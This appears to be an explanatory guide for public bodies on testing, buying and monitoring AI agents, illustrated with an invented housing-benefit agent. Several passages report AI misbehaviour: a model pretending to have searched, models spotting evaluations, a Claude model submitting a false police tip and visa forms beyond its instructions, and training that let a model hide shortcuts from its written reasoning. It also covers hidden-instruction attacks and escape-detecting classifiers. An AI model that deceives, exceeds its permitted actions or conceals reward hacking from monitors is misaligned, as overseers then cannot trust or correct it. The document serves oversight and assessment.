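OpenAI has tried a version of this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They then used the rate of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, against 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. When rates had barely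 changed, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one was often more accurate.

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The actual figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the test and live set-ups. A housing office's forecast could be wrong by as much if its test copy lacks, for example, the link to the payment system.

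Replaying old cases has another weakness for an agent that asks questions. If it asks for a payslip that the original caseworker never requested, the file contains no answer. Testers can play the claimant or have another model do so, but from then on the case is partly invented. The agent fails this stage if it discloses one claimant's details to another, or if it makes more serious errors than staff made on the same claims.

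Testers should next try hostile inputs, such as uploaded documents with hidden instructions and callers who pretend to be someone else. The rule of three is little help here because attackers do not pick cases at random. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, somebody who sends 100 documents has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should record what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves, because a blocked attempt is evidence both that the permissions work and that the model was fooled. Banerjee and colleagues counted a forbidden action as a failure even if the software had blocked it.

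One forbidden action that gets through should end this stage, and the office should tighten the agent's permissions before it starts again.

In shadow running, the agent handles the same live requests as staff but sends no letters and changes no records. This shows how it copes with the current mix of claims, incomplete files and a Monday backlog. Staff should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, because it may influence them. If staff and the agent disagree on 5% of 1,000 daily requests, a senior officer has 50 cases a day to settle, and some of the mistakes will turn out to be the staff's. The officer also needs to check a sample of cases where they agree, since both may be applying the same faulty rule.

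Three days of shadow running would yield 3,000 cases, but three quiet days in May do not represent the week when annual rent increases arrive. Shadow running should last until it has covered a busy period, and stop early if the agent makes a serious error that the planned checks would have let through. Claimants never see the agent's letters during this stage, so the office cannot learn whether the letters are clear to them.

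Only a limited live launch can show that, and it can hurt people, so the assessment has to be signed first. The office might give the agent 50 requests a day for 20 working days. If all 1,000 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The office should choose the requests at random, because a launch confined to easy claims would make the agent look more reliable than it is. If the office leaves out people whose addresses are protected, as it may well want to, the results do not apply to them, and the agent should not handle their requests when the launch widens.

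AI developers have found serious problems at this late stage before. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's 24-hour review of a model before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour emerged afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that safety should depend more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before launch.

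A serious error that reaches a claimant should end the live launch, or at least the agent's use of the action that caused it. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose benefit was wrongly cut may not notice until a rent payment fails. The launch should run past the deadline for appeals, and staff should phone a sample of claimants rather than wait for complaints.

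Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full service, and raising those minimums as the agent gains autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to an official who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unchecked.

### When tests differ from live work

Even a large, careful test covers only the kinds of claim the office had at the time, and it can't be expected to catch rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a one-in-10-million failure will probably not appear in a test of one million conversations, and a city will never test on that scale.

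A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable live situations, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the description was right. So the office can't correct for the gap between test and live behavior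 by subtracting a few points from the test result.

The office can make its tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled about 5% of replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real ones. Made-up claimants need ordinary names and addresses, untidy documents and a plausible history with the office.

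The office should also compare error rates from one stage to the next. If the agent got 0.5% of past cases wrong and gets 3% wrong in shadow running, somebody has to find out why before the live launch. The cause could be a missing data link, a change in the claims, or a model that behaved differently because it detected the earlier test.

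## Transparency and what vendors disclose

A public body can test an agent thoroughly and still not know what data its model learned from, how it has failed for other customers, or which subcontractors handle claimants' files. For this it depends on the vendor. Transparency means disclosure of what a system is, how its makers tested it and where public bodies use it. It also matters to people who take no part in the purchase:

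| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The public buyer | Whether to buy the agent, and which actions to allow | Test results, the origin of the training data, known failures, a list of subcontractors |
| The public | Whether to question or oppose the agent's use | A register entry on what the agent does, who supplies it and how well it works |
| The person affected | Whether to accept a decision or challenge it | Notice that an AI is involved, reasons for the decision, a way to reach staff |

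One document can't serve both the people an agent affects and the buyers who have to assess it. A tenant whose benefit has just fallen doesn't need 40 pages on training data, but a buyer deciding whether to let the agent change addresses needs more than a one-page register entry.

People often use "transparency" to mean observability and explanation as well as disclosure. Suppose the hypothetical housing-benefit agent proposes cutting Ms Ahmed's payment, and an official approves the cut. The office knows from the vendor's disclosure that the agent misread 2% of payslips in tests, but not whether it misread hers. To find out, staff need observability, the ability to see what the agent is doing and to reconstruct what it did in a given case. Ms Ahmed needs an explanation that gives the facts the office relied on, the rule it applied and the result. The vendor's test results wouldn't give her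 that, even if all of them were published, and the office could explain her case correctly while knowing very little about the model.

### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

The best evidence on what vendors tell public buyers comes from the GovAI Coalition. US state and local governments formed it in 2023, and it has grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition, but it is otherwise voluntary. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

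*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and drew on about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, then discussed their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure.

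Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 received the top score of 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even vendors who scored 2 rarely said whom the data described. For example, one disclosed that its permitting tool was trained on old municipal project files, but not which municipalities they came from.

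Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. The numbers other vendors gave were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. If that meant 18 right answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. At the housing office's 1,000 requests a day, that would mean anywhere from ten wrong results a day to more than 300. If it meant 900 out of 1,000, the range would shrink to between 88% and 92%. None of the vendors had tested on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

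Some vendors answered the question about performance with time savings, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Such figures are useful to managers but do not measure the quality of the reports. When the coalition asked about responsible AI policies, many vendors left the field blank, supplied a broken link or replied that the work was still "in progress".

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so a vendor could earn a 3 for a frank account of a poor product. The sample probably makes the industry look more open than it is, because these vendors chose to take part in a transparency initiative. The products ranged from chatbots for residents to tools that detect urban blight. A vendor selling an agent would have more to disclose, including every tool the agent can call and the permissions it needs.

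### Why vendors hold back

The vendors interviewed mostly favoured openness, and several thought it won them business. They wrote so little on the form more because of who might read it. US public-records laws let outsiders request documents that companies send to government bodies, and one vendor said that whatever it wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without lawyers worried about this most. Another vendor said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge".

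Other vendors did not have the answers. Many build on another company's model and have never seen its training data or the licences for that data. Some wrote on the form that they were integrators and that performance depended on the customer's data and set-up. This is usually true, but the buyer still has nobody to ask, because its contract is with the vendor.

Vendors and buyers also wanted different things from the form. Because the coalition's registry works as a marketplace, vendors treated the form as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Buyers mostly wanted evidence that a product was safe to use. But a finance specialist in a small city reported not caring how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem, and officials admitted that they might not understand detailed technical answers. The coalition reviews forms mainly for completeness.

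Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but is not a sufficient assessment on its own. When an answer is vague, the buyer can ask for details. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", so an official could ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on a case and how often they overrule the system. The researchers recommend combining the form with independent audits, trials in a closed environment and the buyer's own tests.

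The evidence that the forms fall short as assessments is stronger than the evidence that they start useful conversations, because anyone can check which fields were left blank. The evidence about conversations comes from what people active in the coalition told researchers who were volunteering there. One privacy specialist described a vendor who answered more openly because the city had made clear that the form was not a "gotcha". Nobody has yet compared purchases that began with a FactSheet with purchases that did not.

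### Whether stricter rules would get better answers

A city can make answers compulsory on its own by rejecting any bid that leaves a field blank, which the coalition could not do with a voluntary form. This works less well against answers that contain little information. Since February 2025, Australia has required federal bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a search for these statements by University of Sydney researchers. Some statements were detailed, others did not meet the government's standard, and very few had the clear, direct link that the responsible agency recommends. The researchers found no statements for 30 bodies that the rule might cover, although the agency considered those bodies out of scope. They want the standard rewritten so that nobody can comply "formally"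 without giving meaningful information.

The study used government bodies' descriptions of themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about vendors. But both will probably answer vaguely when a compulsory question allows it, as "Describe your performance metrics" does. The housing office could instead ask how many cases the vendor tested, where the cases came from, how many ended in a serious error, how the errors were spread across groups of claimants, and which version of the model was tested. A vendor that has run no such test would have to say so.

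Some deals may also fall outside procurement rules. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at the UK's technology department call its partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further. A public body should ask the same questions whatever it calls the arrangement.

Confidential disclosure addresses vendors' fear of competitors, since only the buyer sees the sensitive material, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer gets it. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reconstructed the federal review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud package for sensitive government data. In 2020, reviewers at FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services for federal agencies, asked Microsoft for diagrams of where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Former reviewers said that Amazon and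 Google routinely provided such diagrams. Microsoft took months to reply, then sent a paper that left out the details the reviewers needed, and the exchange continued this way for most of five years.

Microsoft maintains that it provided "comprehensive documentation", and its main contact with the government blamed the lack of a standard for such diagrams, although the reviewers say they supplied a template. Agencies were free to use the product during the review, and it spread through the government. By late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers still lacked confidence in their assessment of its security, but they felt they had little choice but to authorise it, largely because so much of Washington already relied on it. A buyer that accepts confidential disclosure should therefore agree the format and a deadline with the vendor, and keep the agent away from live cases until the material arrives.

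Independent assessment is supposed to help buyers who can't judge the material themselves. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA, notes that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. In FedRAMP's system, however, the cloud company hires and pays the assessor. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Microsoft's two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. The reviewer said both recommended the product anyway. Kratos denies this account and stands by its assessment, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

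FedRAMP had even encouraged assessors to share in confidence any concerns they would leave out of an official report for fear of upsetting their clients. The General Services Administration, which houses the programme, told ProPublica that having companies pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this arrangement saves taxpayers money and lets the programme handle more products than its own staff could. But FedRAMP would have little need for a confidential channel if assessors felt free to put their concerns in official reports.

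The case concerns cloud security and relies heavily on unnamed former staff, so it is a warning about AI assessments and does not measure how reliable they are. Payment may explain why the assessors kept quiet, but not why they lacked the information. An assessor hired by the buyer would have had the same trouble getting the diagrams, but less reason to recommend the product without them. The buyer should therefore choose the assessor and receive the report directly, and the report should list everything the vendor declined to show. Cities buying the same agent could share the cost. If an assessment cost 60,000 (an invented figure), 20 cities would pay 3,000 each, and each city would then only have to test how the agent handles that city's rules and records.

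Buyers already treat security certificates, such as SOC 2 and those based on ISO standards, as evidence of sound basic practices. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, its bias or its fitness for a particular service. They advise the GovAI Coalition not to base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, because a certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Assessors' own credentials have the same limitation. FedRAMP calls its recognition of an assessor a "minimum bar" and says that nobody involved in granting it reviews technical expertise in much depth. A security certificate is still worth asking for as evidence about security.

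### The trade-secret objection

Many agents are largely another company's model plus the vendor's instructions and connections to other systems. A rival that obtained those instructions could copy much of a small firm's product in a few weeks. If a city insisted on publishing them, small firms might stop bidding and leave the city with only large vendors to choose from. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies withhold information that would harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a process.

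Most of the information a buyer needs would not let a competitor rebuild the agent. This includes its error rate, the number of cases in its test, a list of past failures and the names of its subcontractors. Disclosing these facts may embarrass the vendor or lose it a sale, but that is different from helping a competitor copy its product, and a public buyer has no duty to prevent it. Amazon and Google gave FedRAMP the diagrams that Microsoft had great difficulty producing, and their businesses seem to have survived the disclosure.

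The housing office can decide item by item who sees the material that really is sensitive. It could publish the agent's permitted actions and overall test results, share the full instructions and known security weaknesses only with its assessor, and not ask for the vendor's training methods unless a test found something that only those methods could explain. The office can't promise more secrecy than public-records law allows. It should tell bidders in advance what the law protects, and ask them to mark the passages they consider secret and give a reason for each.

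Secrecy is hardest to defend when the agent's instructions contain rules about people's entitlements. If the vendor has told the agent to treat a missing payslip as a sign of undeclared income, that instruction works like a regulation for claimants, even if the vendor regards the file containing it as its property. As with Michigan's rule on missed questionnaires, people can't effectively contest the rule unless they know it exists. The office should write and publish such rules itself, and the vendor can still keep confidential how its software applies them.

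None of this helps when the vendor doesn't know the answer. The vendor can still name the model and its version, pass on whatever the model provider has published, and write "unknown" for the rest. The office should count each "unknown" as a risk, whereas in Canada's questionnaire an unknown answer to a risk question lowers the score.

### Public registers

The UK has one of the most developed public registers of government algorithms. Public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to describe a tool, its purpose and its part in decisions, and the government publishes the completed records online. The ATRS was voluntary when it was first published in November 2021, and public bodies produced roughly six records in about two and a half years. The government then made it mandatory for central departments. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency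 Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 53 new records in the following 12 months, for a total of 59. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. A later count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* found 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The requirement probably caused most of this growth, but it took time and a lot of help from the centre of government. Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, noted that a mandate alone did not make departments act at once, because they first had to work out which algorithms they were using.

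The register's completeness is harder to judge. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year, and that this gives a "full picture" of central government. But the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so a tool that nobody identified doesn't count as missing. The target also excluded tools identified after March 2025 and the many public bodies that work at arm's length from departments, although the requirement to publish records extends to some of those bodies. Comparing the register with departments' contracts and payments to AI companies would be a better check than comparing it with their own lists.

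The requirement doesn't cover city councils, which are only encouraged to publish. If the invented housing office were in the UK, it could start the agent without an ATRS record. It would still do well to publish one, listing each action the agent can take, which actions an official checks, who supplies the agent and the model, the latest test results and a phone number for staff. The record also needs a date, and the office needs to publish a new version whenever the model or the agent's permissions change.

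Few claimants will ever read the record, but journalists, researchers and welfare advisers are more likely to. An adviser who sees five clients in a month with the same mistake about weekly pay could look up whether the office uses an agent to read payslips, and ask the office to check other claimants' too. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it studied whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but it gives no results.

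### Telling people that an AI is involved

Since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems left this right in place. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

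The duty to inform falls on the system's "provider", which must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first contact with it. A public buyer can also be a provider, because the Act's definition includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions an agent and launches it as "City Housing Help" may therefore carry the duty itself.

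The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a sentence in the terms and conditions, the name "assistant", or a general statement that services on the website use AI is not enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If members of the public may use the system, the notice has to work for children, older people and people with disabilities. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that a system must disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks. No notice is necessary where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, but a benefits office whose claimants include people in distress or with little English should not rely on that exception.

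The Commission's guidelines go further for agents, which should disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that emails an employer to check a payslip would therefore have to name the housing office. The guidelines are not binding, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, argues that they exceed the text of the Act by including any agent capable of interacting with people, when the Act covers systems "intended" to do so. A public body can follow the stricter reading without disadvantage.

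Article 50 does not cover a message that a member of staff has properly reviewed and sent. In the invented office, staff read and send every letter the agent drafts, so those letters need no notice. If the office later sends simple acknowledgements without staff reading them first, the exception will no longer apply, and those that claimants can reply to will probably need a notice.

As a result, a claimant who chats with the agent about opening hours must be told that it is an AI, but a claimant whose benefit is cut might not be told that the agent proposed the cut, as long as an official approved it and posted the letter. Article 26(11) of the AI Act fills this gap by requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that this requirement now starts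 on 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require organisations to tell the claimant about the agent's role in the cut.

A city can close this gap with two sentences in its letters. It also has to give reasons, because a notice that "AI helped with this decision" gives the claimant nothing to check. The Robodebt letters had the same fault. A better letter to Ms Ahmed would tell her that the office has reduced her benefit because her payslip of 3 October shows higher weekly pay than the office had on file. It would also tell her that software prepared the change, name the official who approved it, and give the deadline for an appeal and a number to call if the payslip covered a month rather than a week. The official should write the reasons from the payslip and the rule rather than ask the agent to explain the change afterwards, since the agent may produce a plausible reason that had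 nothing to do with the proposal.

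## Observability and what must be recorded

An official can write that letter to Ms Ahmed only if the office knows which payslip the agent read and what it did next. An office has observability if staff can notice a problem within hours and reconstruct one person's case months later.

An office may be able to detect faults but not reconstruct individual cases, or the reverse. A dashboard that counts failed requests but discards the details would alert staff to a fault, but they couldn't use it to find out what happened to Ms Ahmed. If the office keeps a complete archive that nobody looks at, staff could reconstruct her case but might not notice the fault. Staff can't make up for a missing record by running the case again, because the agent may act differently the second time and the model provider may have withdrawn the old version.

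Stored chat transcripts are not enough either, because they contain only what the claimant and the agent wrote to each other. If Ms Ahmed writes that she has moved and the agent replies that it has updated her address, the exchange looks like good service even if the agent changed the address on somebody else's file. Some of the agent's work, such as preparing a payment proposal from an uploaded payslip, may involve no conversation.

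### What a trace contains

A trace is the time-stamped record of every step an agent took on one task. The Government of Canada asks for logs of the tools an agent used, the actions it took, the approvals people gave, and the key inputs and outputs. For the invented housing-benefit office, a usable trace would have at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Request 2207, claimant 4471 | Whose case was it? |
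| Agent identity | Housing agent 1 | Which agent acted, and with what permissions? |
| Model and instruction version | Model 3.2, instructions 18 | Did the fault start with an update? |
| Sources read | Payslip of 3 October; 2026 rent limits | What did the agent rely on? |
| Tool called | Change address | What did it try to do? |
| Result | Register confirmed the change | What actually happened? |
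| Approval | Name of the official, time opened, time decided | Who agreed, and how long did they look? |
| Time | 09:14:11 | In what order did things happen? |

The recorded result of an action has to come from the system that carried it out, because the agent may be wrong about what it did. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. A log of the model's intentions would have shown these forms as filled in but not submitted.

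The trace should also include attempts that the software blocked and a copy of what the official saw when approving a proposal. If the approval screen showed the new payment but not the payslip, the official could not have caught a misread payslip. Cressman recommends an "accessible" audit trail, and a caseworker preparing for an appeal should be able to read the trace without help from the IT department.

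The record of each step needs the number of its request and the number of the step that led to it. Suppose the housing agent asks the city's translation agent to read a letter in Arabic. If the translation steps have the same request number, staff can follow the case from one system into the other. Otherwise, they can match the two suppliers' logs only by time. With 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day, a new one arrives about every 29 seconds, so several will often be in progress at once.

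The office also needs its own copy of the traces, delivered as the agent works and in a format that other software can read. If the traces exist only inside the vendor's product, the office can see only what that product displays and may lose the traces when the contract ends. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a widely used format for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI include standard names for the agent, the model and the tool the agent called.

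As of late 2025, the project still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. A buyer should check their current status and specify a version. The office would also have to add its own fields, such as the claimant number and the official's approval.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The Government of Canada wants every action logged in a system that the agent can't change. It is safest if the agent doesn't write the log at all. The software that checks the agent's permissions can write it instead, because it already handles every tool request. It should write one entry before each action and another with the result. If it can't write the first entry, it should block the action. If the second entry is missing, staff know that the action may have happened and can check the register.

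Neither the agent's login nor the vendor's engineers should have the right to edit or delete entries, since the vendor may have an interest in removing embarrassing ones. The software can make tampering easier to detect by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches its contents. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint from that entry on, so the office should send the latest one each night to someone outside the office, such as the city's auditor.

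### Alerts

Some events should alert a person the first time they happen, such as an agent's attempt to use a tool outside its permissions, even if the software blocks it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger measure for the company's own tests. A classifier, which is software that sorts events into categories, checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking an error is better than reporting it afterwards, wherever software can recognise it in time.

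Other faults appear only in the totals, as the jump in Michigan's fraud findings did. The housing office should track the daily number of address changes, rejected proposals and cases that the agent passes to staff, both overall and by language and type of claim. A gap in the log should also trigger an alert, since a logging failure can be mistaken for low activity.

Too many false alerts are almost as bad as no alerts, because staff will probably stop reading them. In an invented example, an agent gets 20 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong, and an alert catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the other 980. Staff would receive 67 alerts a day, 49 of them false, and after a few weeks many would probably close them unread. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the total to about 23 alerts a day, most of them real.

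An alert also has to reach someone with the power to stop the agent. The office can check this by setting off an alert every few weeks, without telling the person on duty, and timing the response.

### A change to the wrong person's address

In the invented service, Ms Ahmed and Mr Silva share a house and claim separately. Ms Ahmed moves out and asks the office to update her address. The agent searches the register by the old address, finds both claimants and picks the first, Mr Silva. As in the city's original plan, staff do not check address changes before they take effect.

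| Time | Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Receive request | Request 2207 from claimant 4471 (Ms Ahmed); model 3.2; instructions 18 |
| 09:14:05 | Search register | Search by address; two results, claimants 3920 and 4471 |
| 09:14:07 | Open file | File 3920 (Mr Silva); permission check passed because the old address matched |
| 09:14:11 | Change address | File 3920; register confirmed the change; no approval required |
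| 09:14:15 | Draft reply | Letter to claimant 4471 confirming the new address; waiting for staff |

The claimant number changes from 4471 to 3920 partway through, which is enough to reveal the mistake, but the member of staff who reads the draft letter sees nothing wrong. Mr Silva's post now goes to Ms Ahmed's new home, and hers still goes to the house they shared. If the office texts Mr Silva to confirm his new address, it tells him where she lives. For someone who has left a violent partner, that text could be the most dangerous part of the error, so a confirmation text should never include the address.

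Suppose 20 of the 80 daily address changes go wrong in this way, which is 2% of all requests. The limit of 120 changes a day doesn't catch the fault, because the total is still 80. Without any other alert, the office might not learn of it until somebody complains about a missing letter five days later. By then the agent would have changed the addresses of 100 people who never asked for it.

Suppose a member of staff picks ten of the morning's 40 address changes at random at midday and compares each with the original request. If ten of the 40 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%. If the office then stops address changes at once, after half a day instead of five days, it will have changed 10 people's addresses by mistake instead of 100. If nobody acts on the finding until midday the next day, the number is 30. In each case, the office may also have failed to carry out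 the requests of as many other people, like Ms Ahmed.

A sample of ten works here because the fault is common. If only one address change in 100 went wrong, staff checking ten would usually miss it. Once the office knows about the fault, it can have the software compare the claimant number on the request with the number on the file and block the change if they differ. The office should keep sampling to find faults that nobody has thought of yet.

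Next, staff have to find the other victims by searching the traces for every address change in which the two numbers differ, which gives them a list within minutes. If the earliest case came just after the office switched to instructions 18, the new instructions are the likely cause. Staff should still check some older cases, because the fault may have been there already but rarer. They should also look for the same mismatch in payment proposals, since an agent that opens the wrong file could propose a cut for the wrong person.

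For each case on the list, staff restore the old address, carry out the original request, find out what the office has posted since, and contact both people. They also have to consider whether the case is a data breach. European data protection law requires an organisation to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search of this kind, in which Anthropic looked for models that had reached the open internet during tests. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, which would have been hard to notice from any single case.

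### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A record is of little use to the people affected if nobody reads it for months. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model reached a site where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page.

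Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description to match. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms.

According to Novaknown's timeline, Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

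Anthropic could reconstruct the event because it had the evidence from the first night. It noticed late because it only began reviewing old test transcripts in July, started with its cybersecurity tests, and left "lower-risk" tests such as this one until last. That order was reasonable for reviewing old material, but a test on live websites needed an alert at the time. A rule that flagged every form sent to an outside site would have caught the tip without anyone having to judge whether the text was true.

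The nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review, and it had reason to check the facts before contacting a police force about a murder case. But it had shut down the test process on the day it found the tip, so it already considered the problem serious, and a short warning that day would have been enough for the police to look. Once told, the police found the entry in their own records within about a day. Both organisations had therefore stored the tip for weeks without anyone at either knowing.

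The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Novaknown objects that a spam filter in Philadelphia limited the impact, rather than anything Anthropic had built, which seems right for this case.

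Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. An alert in May could have prevented the other 19 and the murder tip if it had led Anthropic to block form submissions in all its tests. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

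This was a developer's test, not a public service, and it affected the police. But a public buyer could easily end up in the same position if its vendor stores every trace and reads them only when someone complains. The buyer needs its own alerts and a deadline for the vendor to warn it of a problem, counted from when the vendor discovers the problem rather than when it finishes investigating.

### Why written reasoning is not a record of actions

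Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a vendor may offer this text as the explanation of what its agent did. The text can be wrong even when it isn't deliberately misleading. In the address example, the reasoning might read "I have found Ms Ahmed's file and will update it" just before the agent opens Mr Silva's file. In the tests that Anthropic searched, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A network log would show that an attack was real even though the model's reasoning, based on that instruction, would describe it as simulated.

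A model's written reasoning can also leave things out, and training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

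*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If those features fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating slightly less.

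This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. The penalty seems to have caused the change, since mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty may not prevent the problem, though. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in toy settings, penalising a model for admitting in its final answer to a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. A public buyer has no practical way of knowing which penalties a model provider used. Even before the penalty took effect in Google's run, the model did not mention about one in nine of its shortcuts.

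The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping for a while, because a list of actions doesn't show why the agent took them. In Singapore's test of an agent for social assistance, the recorded reasoning showed why the agent passed on personal details it should have left out. Staff can treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up, and rely on the trace for what happened.

### Privacy and cost

A trace that recorded every detail would duplicate the case file, including people's incomes, health problems and protected addresses, often in a system that more technicians can open. The Government of Canada says departments should log the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent passed to the tool. They should log the raw values only when they need them for oversight, security or programme integrity, and under their usual privacy controls. OpenTelemetry's conventions similarly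 leave out the model's input and output text by default.

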